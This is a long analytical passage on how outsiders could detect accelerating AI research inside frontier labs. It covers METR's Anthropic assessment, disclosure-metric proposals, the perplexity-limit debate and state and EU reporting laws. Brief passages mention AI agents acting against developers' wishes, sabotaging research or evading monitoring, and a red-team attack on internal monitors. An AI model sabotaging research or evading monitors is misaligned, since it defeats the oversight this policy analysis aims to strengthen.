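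Still, METR's finding came about a year after the faster pace seems to have begun. METR published the report only a week after the work at Anthropic ended, so most of the delay came from the late start. If METR had begun in February and published in May, it would have had fewer models to analyse, but the public would have been warned six months sooner.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

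METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, perhaps about 80%. That is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added about 0.8, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. If the pace rose only to 1.3, AI added about 0.24.

METR called this judgement very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

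The 80% figure applies only to October 2026. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's April account of Mythos Preview. The company interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Human discoveries could have started the acceleration, and AI could later have done enough of the work to sustain it.

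AI was still mostly helping people rather than replacing them. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers had seen early signs that it might do so soon. The acceleration therefore came before anything close to full automation. In its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had warned that this could happen.

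### Whether chips deserve some of the credit

R&D compute includes experiments as well as training, so its growth could speed up even if growth in training compute does not. At OpenAI in 2024, the final training runs of released models used only about a tenth of R&D compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab with more productive researchers would want many more chips for experiments, and that those chips account for much of the speedup.

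The argument uses Greenblatt's rough formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, each chip becomes more valuable because more ideas are waiting for a test. The lab should add chips until the extra progress from one more is no longer worth its cost. If chips always cost the same, the formula implies that a lab whose researchers become *K* times as productive should also use *K* times as much R&D compute. Progress then speeds up by

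*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

so labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%, measured on a logarithmic scale because the two effects multiply. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the resulting split. Of the 80% that METR credited to AI, Tadepalli gives 44 percentage points to AI and 36 to compute. The other 20% remains unexplained.

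Some of METR's interviews support this. One researcher felt limited only by ideas and computing power, no longer by code. Another described testing ten ideas at once, which takes more computing power than testing one.

The argument is weaker if Anthropic could not add chips so easily. The next table shows the formula's results for a lab that makes only part of the ideal increase in R&D compute, again on a logarithmic scale. The last column still uses METR's assumption that other factors caused 20% of the acceleration.

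| Part of the ideal increase in compute | AI's share of the joint effect of AI and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% |
| 30% | 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 71% | 57% |
| All | 55% | 44% |

Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic would have made less than a third of the ideal increase after a year, since allocating computing power is one of a frontier lab's most important decisions. Rising costs are a better objection, because a lab that wants more chips for research has to buy them at high prices or take them from customers and training runs. Tadepalli calculates that the cost of adding computing power would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling for AI to be credited with 80% of the joint effect. Anthropic paid much more for short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026, but its average cost probably rose by less than that.

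AI's share also depends on the formula's weights, and would be much higher if labour counted nine times as much as computing power. Tadepalli considers that weighting unlikely because Epoch AI estimates that labs spend more on computing power for R&D than on staff, and companies tend to spend more on inputs that contribute more.

Anthropic's finances provide only a rough check. The company spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, or around $1 billion a quarter. If its reported 85% margin accounts for the cost of serving customers, it spent up to $3.9 billion on R&D compute in the second quarter of 2026. Spending seems to have nearly quadrupled in less than a year. But Tadepalli's argument depends on R&D compute growing faster than before, and fast growth was already normal in the industry. OpenAI's power capacity, for example, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Without Anthropic's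 earlier figures, outsiders can't tell whether its growth sped up.

METR's report does not settle the question. It ruled out training compute and also found no significant shortage of computing power for experiments over the next 12 months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic could keep adding chips as its researchers became more productive.

The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. By Tadepalli's own reasoning, Anthropic would have had little reason to add so many research chips without AI's help. Without both the AI and the extra chips, it would have lost nearly all of the 80%, but if it had lost the AI and kept the chips, it would have lost only the 44 points. Both figures could be right because they measure different things. The difference affects forecasts because an acceleration that needs many more chips will slow down when the lab can't get them.

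### Cotra's tenfold uplift and the possible takeoff

Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold labour uplift rests on a different assumption, that the lab's computing power grew no faster than before. If R&D compute had instead grown in proportion to the uplift, researchers would have needed much less help from AI to produce the same speedup.

| | Cotra | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in R&D compute | No faster than before | Faster, in proportion to labour uplift |
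| Initial uplift needed for software progress 2 to 3 times as fast | 4 to 9 | 2 to 3 |
| Main limit on further acceleration | Whether AI improves faster than ideas get harder to find | How many chips the lab can add, and at what cost |

The figures in Tadepalli's column come from the formula, on the assumption that AI and compute produced all the extra software progress. They would be lower if hiring or other factors contributed.

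A tenfold uplift in Cotra's sense would be as if each researcher did ten days of work for every day that passed outside the lab. This is a bigger gain than a lab would get from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way, repeat work and wait for the same results.

A larger uplift makes a takeoff more plausible. Cotra expects better models to speed up researchers further, which would produce still better models. A simple extrapolation of that loop leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Cotra calls the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz considers the reported progress several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude could lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

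For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, AI has to improve research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI was not yet doing so, although it was getting closer.

Anthropic was still adding chips and people, so its progress could speed up for a while even below that threshold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is some of the strongest support for Cotra's forecast, but readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, so Cotra's extrapolation relies on the same limited evidence other readers have.

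### Trusting a verdict without most of the evidence

Readers can examine the index scores behind METR's claim that progress sped up, and compare them with those of public models. They have much less evidence for METR's claim that AI caused most of the current acceleration, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it.

| Conclusion | What readers can check | What they must take on trust |
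|---|---|---|
| Progress about twice as fast | The index trend and how it changes under other assumptions | Supporting measurements from training |
| Training compute not the cause | Rough public estimates of computing power | Anthropic's training records |
| About 80% due to AI | Staff comments and economic models | Most of the reasoning and evidence |
| No obvious bottleneck for a year | Public estimates of chip supply | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

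Anthropic could remove evidence from the report but could not change METR's conclusions, which took the removed evidence into account. This makes the report more trustworthy than one in which Anthropic had chosen the evidence and readers had to draw their own conclusions. Anthropic still had some influence over what METR saw, because it could turn down requests and had dropped the check on how it divided its computing power.

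Readers also lose the chance to find mistakes. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Tadepalli's post, for example, gives a different explanation for the same result, which readers could have tested directly if METR had published figures for the growth of R&D compute.

The redactions make METR's report weaker evidence, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 25% chance that progress has doubled, and that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and a report of a doubling raises the observer's estimate to 57%. If independent experts had checked all the evidence and cut the rate of false alarms to 5%, the ratio would be 16 and the estimate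 would rise to 84%.

METR could be biased in either direction. It needs labs' cooperation, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. An organisation that studies dangers from AI might also be too ready to find one. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team simply found what it was looking for.

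Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much. His agreement is useful because he had access to the missing evidence, though he had a stake in a company that was about to sell shares. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details could show other labs how to move faster. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report.

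### Access to four companies

Earlier in the year, METR had obtained access to more labs for a different purpose. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. Between 16 February and 16 March, each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used the models. Each answered a detailed questionnaire, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary.

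According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. They had no editorial control over the rest of that report. Except where it noted otherwise, the companies withheld nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

METR has also worked with less independence. In a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 published in September, METR (2026) examined whether AI was already dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. METR had ten business days to test the model, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

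| | Frontier Risk Report | Opus 5.5 evaluation | November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Four | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Length of access | One month | Ten business days of model testing | Eleven weeks |
| Could METR test unreleased models? | Yes, and read their reasoning | Yes, one model before release | No, but it saw their scores |
| Company's control over publication | Approved non-public evidence | Could review and edit the text | Could redact non-public information |

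Anthropic staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, more than a month before news of it reached the public. The terms of the Frontier Risk Report would have let METR test a model like this. But a single month of testing shows what models can do and gives little evidence of how fast they are improving. To measure a speedup, METR would have to repeat the exercise or obtain older results, as it did at Anthropic.

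The redactions probably differed so much because the two studies covered different kinds of confidential information. A lab can disclose that its agents might misbehave without helping a rival build better ones, but rivals could use measurements of how fast its algorithms are improving, and what is holding them back, to decide where to concentrate their research. Evidence about the pace of progress is therefore especially risky for a lab to publish, although it is also especially useful for detecting a takeoff.

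No comparable public assessment covers the speed of research at the other three companies. Research at OpenAI or Google could have sped up more than at Anthropic, or hardly at all, and METR's November report would not show it. Anthropic is also a poor guide to the other companies because a lab with more to hide would be less likely to invite evaluators.

In October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, warning that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a broader plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable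 to that of the company's own risk assessors. A permanent team could notice a change in the pace of AI development within weeks, but under the October arrangement Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

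## Proposals for disclosing internal AI progress

METR could publish its conclusion about Anthropic but little of the evidence, and the conclusion came about a year after the faster pace began. Several groups have proposed that frontier labs regularly report a standard set of measurements. These reports would be less thorough than METR's study, but labs could issue them often and outsiders could use them to compare labs.

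### Fourteen metrics for automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published by Chan and colleagues in March 2026, proposed 14 metrics in four groups. The metrics include measures of automation, the pace of progress, and how well people oversee the work.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. AI's scores on research tasks<br>2. AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams<br>3. Share of staged sabotage attempts that the lab catches<br>4. Tests for misaligned behaviour<br>5. Compute efficiency |
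| Staff surveys | 6. AI use and productivity gains<br>7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | 8. How researchers spend their time<br>9. Defects in AI's work, by level of human review<br>10. Real incidents of AI subverting research |
| Organisation | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance<br>12. Division of computing power<br>13. Computing's share of R&D spending<br>14. What AI may do without human approval |

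Five of these (numbers 5, 8, 11, 12 and 13) bear most directly on speed.

Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring software progress itself. A lab would report how much less computing power it needs each year to reach a fixed score, and a takeoff should make that requirement fall much faster. The change is hard to see in yearly percentages, though. If better algorithms normally cut the requirement by two-thirds a year, progress twice as fast would cut it by 89%, and progress three times as fast by 96%. The time needed to halve the requirement shows the change more clearly, because it would drop from 7.6 months to 3.8 and then 2.5.

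Efficiency can also seem to jump because a lab has built bigger models. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one level of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. A lab might also need less compute to reach an old score without improving its best one. Publishing this metric would reveal relatively little, and leading labs may want to advertise it, so they could reasonably make it public.

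A lab could install software that records how much of the day its researchers spend doing research themselves and how much they spend directing or reviewing AI. The second share should grow in a takeoff, but it could also grow because the company changed its priorities. Once a researcher directs AI all day, the measure can't rise any further, even if the number of agents grows from ten to a thousand. Company-wide averages could be public, but detailed breakdowns should go to auditors because they might reveal strategy and worry staff about privacy.

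The number of researchers at a lab, like the number of job advertisements, could rise or fall in a takeoff. Researchers may become more valuable until AI can do their whole job, so a lab could keep hiring for some time. Chan and colleagues also suggest watching for a widening gap between the most and least productive researchers, although labs have no reliable way to measure research performance. Outsiders can already estimate headcount from LinkedIn. Salaries and performance data should go only to auditors.

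A takeoff should shift computing power towards running AI models inside the lab. Outsiders need labs to disclose how they divide their computing power, since a rough calculation from Anthropic's revenue left anywhere from 7% to 80% of its capacity for research. The same shift could happen without a takeoff if a lab began using models to write more training data, or adopted a model that needs more computing power per answer. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals protect trade secrets but could hide a takeoff at one lab. If one of five equally fast labs tripled its pace and the others stayed the same, the average pace would rise by only 40%.

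Chan and colleagues also propose sending governments the capital share, which is computing's share of R&D spending. It should rise if a lab buys chips to run AI researchers instead of hiring people. This is probably the weakest of the five measures. Suppose a lab spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers, a share of 80%. If AI made its research five times faster with the same chips and staff, the share would still be 80%. If chip rents rose by 30% and nothing else changed, the share would rise to 84%.

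### What labs could disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues drew up a more practical list in April 2026, covering models that do AI research or other sensitive work inside a lab.

| Category | Examples of disclosures |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the models relate to public ones and where they are far ahead; scores on a few benchmarks for AI research; their share of the lab's internal AI use |
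| Usage | What tasks they do; whether they usually work alone for seconds, minutes, hours or days; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Monitoring and other safeguards; how the lab has tried to defeat them; results of misalignment tests |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; roughly how many staff have access; planned responses to worrying behaviour |

A lab would publish benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming. Both take a lot of computing power and care to run, and the best models may soon score too high for either to show further progress. The proposed disclosures also omit the date when staff first used each model, so outsiders would still have to guess how long the lab used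 it internally before release.

In a January 2025 article on the dangers of unreleased models, METR argued that labs should test models earlier, monitor how staff use them, protect them better against theft, and be more open about them before release. In Apollo Research's report on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues proposed a larger role for governments. Labs would write rules for who may use an internal model and for what, set up an internal oversight board, share critical information with selected government bodies, and plan with them for emergencies.

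Under Apollo's approach, officials could learn of a takeoff while the public knew nothing. That might be enough to prevent some disasters, but it would leave voters, smaller countries and independent researchers dependent on what those officials chose to tell them.

### How quarterly reports would perform in a takeoff

Suppose a lab reports its progress one month after the end of each quarter. A takeoff begins on the first day of a quarter at twice the earlier pace and doubles in speed every four months. The reports would look like this:

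| Month of publication | Average speedup in the report | Actual speedup on that date | Progress since the quarter ended, at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4 months |
| 7 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 6 months |
| 10 | 7.4 | 11.3 | 10 months |
| 13 | 12.5 | 19.0 | 17 months |

Each report understates the current pace by about a third, because it averages a whole quarter and comes out a month late.

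The reports would still give much earlier warning than public models. The first one shows 7.9 months of progress in three months. If each score is typically off by 1.5 months of progress, that is 2.3 standard errors above normal, enough to raise an alarm in month 4. Someone relying on public releases with a four-month delay would not be able to raise it until month 8, when the lab would have made 35 months of progress, up from 12 in month 4.

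A takeoff is unlikely to start in the first week or so of a quarter. If it started later, the first report would probably not stand out from the noise, so outsiders would not detect the takeoff until the second report, between months 4 and 7, after 12 to 25 months of progress.

Quarterly reports become less useful as progress speeds up. Just before the fourth report, the newest public figures would be four months old and would leave out 55 months' worth of progress. Monthly reports published two weeks after each month ends would reduce the gap to about 17 months' worth.

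Charnock and colleagues' rule has an advantage here because a lab in a takeoff should have major updates much more often than every 90 days. But the lab decides what counts as major, and a lab that continuously improved a single model might claim it never had a major update. A rule could instead require a report each time a lab's best score rose by three months of ordinary progress. In month 12 of this takeoff, that would mean a report about every six days. Labs couldn't test models carefully that often, so the rule would need automated tests.

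### The exchange over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that labs already track during training. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values of both measures indicate better predictions.

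In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures from GPT-3.5 onwards and argued that labs should use loss to set shared safety standards. He proposed common limits that labs would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7.

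Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards before labs passed each limit. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the essay as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

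OpenAI's curve gives mixed support for using perplexity to detect acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the curve barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone relying on it would have missed the doubling of public progress in 2024, which came from reasoning models. The loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards, with another large drop for OpenAI's next internal model. Mowshowitz takes this as further evidence that progress is accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of test text.

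On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. The table uses figures from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

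| OpenAI model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about a year and a half of recent industry progress, if Anthropic's scale is close to the public one.

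Kaplan's other two objections concern labs' incentives. A lab could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit might also push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

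The two labs' numbers are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a loss of 1.17 per word. If one uses 1.3 tokens per word and the other 1.6, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.73. Measuring loss per character on the same text would fix this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily put together a shared set of test texts (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

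An observer can detect an acceleration even if the labs' scores aren't comparable, by comparing each lab with its own past. Even without an agreed limit, the exchange gave outsiders rare measurements from inside two labs, because both curves included models the public couldn't use. Faisal reports that on the same day, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, far below outside estimates. Anyone using those estimates would have attributed too much of Anthropic's progress to chips and too little to algorithms.

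A limit could make software progress harder to see. Larsen and colleagues, who support the proposal with reservations, warn that labs would keep discovering better algorithms they weren't allowed to use at full scale. Published losses would stay flat while those discoveries accumulated, and a lab that broke the limit could then improve very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict algorithmic progress too.

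Kaplan proposes tracking loss, a capability score taken after all training, results from tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is the most relevant to a takeoff and the hardest to define, as the disagreements over METR's 80% figure showed. Lorica (2026) also argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work deserves at least as much attention as model performance.

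Faisal writes that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed that labs wait a set number of days after training a new frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. The delay could help with detection as well as safety, because auditors would have time to test the model before it helped build its successor.

### Sharing the models or the methods

A stronger proposal would require any lab that uses a model internally to let researchers at rival labs use it too. The main aim is to reduce competition to automate AI research. A lab would gain less from building the best automated researcher if its competitors could use the same one, so it might invest elsewhere.

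A rule requiring AI developers to give rival labs access to each new model as soon as internal use began would make a takeoff much harder to hide. Rival researchers could test the model, and their safety teams might find problems that the developer had missed. Thousands more people would know what the best internal models could do. The public would still find out only if one of them disclosed it, unless the rule also covered independent evaluators who could publish their results.

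The scheme would be difficult to enforce. A lab could give rivals a weaker version, charge them an absurd price, or keep its best model within a small team and deny that it was in general use. The scheme might also speed up AI progress at first, since lagging labs would get better tools. A rule that covered only American labs would leave Chinese labs free to keep their models secret.

AI 2040, a governance plan from the AI Futures Project, proposes that labs immediately publish every advance in algorithms, under an international agreement that also controls data centres and training. Outsiders could then retrain small models with the new methods and measure the pace of software progress without relying on any lab's figures.

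Checking that a lab has published every idea is far harder than checking that it has shared a model. Inspectors would have to look for unpublished methods in code, experiment records and the work of perhaps millions of AI agents. A takeoff might also produce thousands of small advances a week, and readers would need AI to work out which ones mattered. Publishing everything would give the same methods to any company or government with enough chips, so the plan also depends on controlling the chips.

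### Who gets the data and who checks it

| Proposal | Who receives the data | How often | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' metrics | The public for less sensitive figures, auditors or governments for the rest | Regularly, with no single schedule | Mostly the lab, with auditors for some metrics |
| Charnock and colleagues' list | The public for summaries, auditors and regulators for details | Benchmarks at major updates or every 90 days | Trusted outsiders, by arrangement |
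| OpenAI's perplexity limits | The public | No schedule yet | Nobody named |
| Kaplan's broader set of measures | Auditors, and the public for some figures | No schedule yet | Auditors working inside the labs |
| Shared access to internal models | Rival labs, possibly evaluators | As soon as internal use begins | The recipients, by testing the models |
| AI 2040's research transparency | Everyone | Immediately | An international system that does not yet exist |

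Most of these designs are weakest at checking what labs report. An auditor who only reads a lab's summary can't tell whether the lab left out its best model. An auditor with access to the lab's computers could list every model that used a large amount of computing power in the past month, test a few of them, and compare the results with the lab's report. Outside checks find things that labs miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

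The public doesn't need all this detail, so an auditor could review it and, within days, publish only each lab's progress speedup, the margin of error for that estimate and the date of the newest model tested. This would resemble METR's work at Anthropic, but it would cover every frontier lab on a fixed schedule and include a few figures that labs could not redact. Laws already require some reports on internal use, but none of the proposals here would by itself compel a lab to take part.

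### The costs of disclosure

Disclosure could help competitors, for example by revealing a new training run. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs first tell auditors and regulators how their internal models are related to their public ones, then publish this after a short delay. The delay works for information about strategy but less well for information about the pace of progress, which goes out of date quickly in a takeoff. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify that. The competitive harm from publishing a few summary figures therefore seems tolerable, at least for a lab that is comfortable revealing its position.

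Disclosure could also intensify a race between labs. If a lab revealed that it had moved most of its computing power to automated research, its rivals might feel pressure to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose keeping those figures confidential, but that would also keep the public from learning about a takeoff. The risk may be smaller than it looks, because rivals already hear about each other through new employees and will often assume the worst. A credible report that a competitor had not sped up might even reassure them.

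A lab could game any single metric. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity because it would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Using several measures also helps, because a lab that deliberately worsened its loss would still have to explain high benchmark scores and a growing share of code written by AI.

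Labs have good security reasons to withhold some information, such as how they monitor their agents, since hackers or the agents themselves could use it to avoid detection. But they can report their pace of progress without describing their safeguards, so security is a poor reason to withhold it.

Labs may choose not to measure what they would have to disclose, which is the most awkward drawback of these proposals. A company that must report every attempt by AI to sabotage its research has less reason to build systems that detect such attempts, and a company that looks harder will appear to have a worse problem. Rules could require particular measurements and treat a missing figure as a failure to comply, or auditors could do the measuring. Choosing figures that labs need anyway would also help. A company can easily stop surveying its staff about AI, but it would struggle to train a frontier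 model without tracking the model's loss, or to run a data centre without knowing what its chips are doing.

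## What the law requires labs to tell governments

California now requires the largest AI developers to send the state summaries of certain risks from using their models internally, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The EU asks labs how they have used each model they sell, including to develop other models. None of these rules directly requires labs to report how fast they are progressing.

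### California and New York

California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It requires companies to report on internal use if they have trained or started to train such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

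Every three months, these companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of whether their own use of a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. A company can set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

SB 53 does not list what a summary must contain. Each company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. What officials learn therefore depends largely on the commitments the company chose to make in its framework. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold, so the company could hardly write an honest assessment without discussing its pace. A lab with no such threshold could write about hacking and biological weapons without mentioning that its research had sped up.

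According to the California State Assembly, late amendments removed internal-use risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. The summaries are now exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. At Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion a year, $1 million is about six and a half minutes of revenue, so bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

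New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and extensive amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the same quarterly summaries but gives officials more power over them. A company needs the state's agreement to report less often, which DWT advises companies to consider requesting. New York may also share the summaries with other government bodies, while SB 53 doesn't include them in its list of reports that California may share.

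New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new law. It could ask every large lab to report how much its AI progress has sped up.

The New York law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so a lab could argue that it doesn't cover a model its staff built and used in California. The law also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports under section 1421 from public records law, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A journalist might cite the error to try to get the reports, though a court would probably follow the legislature's obvious intention to exempt them.

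### The EU's model reports

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. A company that signs it sends the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time the model goes on sale, and updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. Charnock and colleagues quote the most relevant part, which requires a description of how the model has been used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". They note that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies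 what a lab should disclose about internal deployment. A lab could probably satisfy the Code by reporting that a model helps its researchers write code and analyse experiments, without saying how much it speeds up their work.

The Code also asks companies to estimate when they will develop a model that reaches a higher level of risk than their existing ones. A speedup could move that date earlier, which a careful official might notice.

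| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Trigger | The lab's assessment of risk from internal use | Same | Sale of a model in the EU |
| Content | A summary of the assessment | Same | The model's risks and uses, including in developing other models |
| Deadline | Every three months, or on the lab's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | By the time of sale, then at least every six months for the top models |
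| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Same | Officials must protect trade secrets, though labs publish some summaries |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

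Only the EU's penalty is large enough to worry a frontier lab. It could reach $600 million for a company with turnover of $20 billion.

### The federal framework and export controls

The US government has relied on early access to models instead of written reports. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

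These measures could tell officials a good deal about a model that is nearly ready for the public, but much less about one that a lab doesn't plan to release, because the 30 days are counted back from the release date.

Export controls could in principle reach further. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the country can count as an export, and frontier labs employ many foreign researchers. The government could therefore require a licence for some internal use and demand information before granting one. This would be a drastic way to learn how fast a lab was progressing, and officials would still need to know there was something to ask about.

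### How rules tied to release miss internal models

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Both define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, and neither counts access for outside testers. A lab could therefore give a model to 5,000 employees and run a million copies of it internally without having to publish this report.

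Lawmakers could have defined "deploy" more broadly. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in early 2025 and found that most used the word in a way that could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some explicitly included internal use. SB 53, which passed that autumn, does not count internal use as deployment for its transparency reports and deals with it separately.

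The EU's AI Act has a similar problem. Its duties apply to models on the EU market, and its introductory text exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that writes the training code for a commercial chatbot is essential to that chatbot, and a lab that wanted to keep the model secret would argue that it is not.

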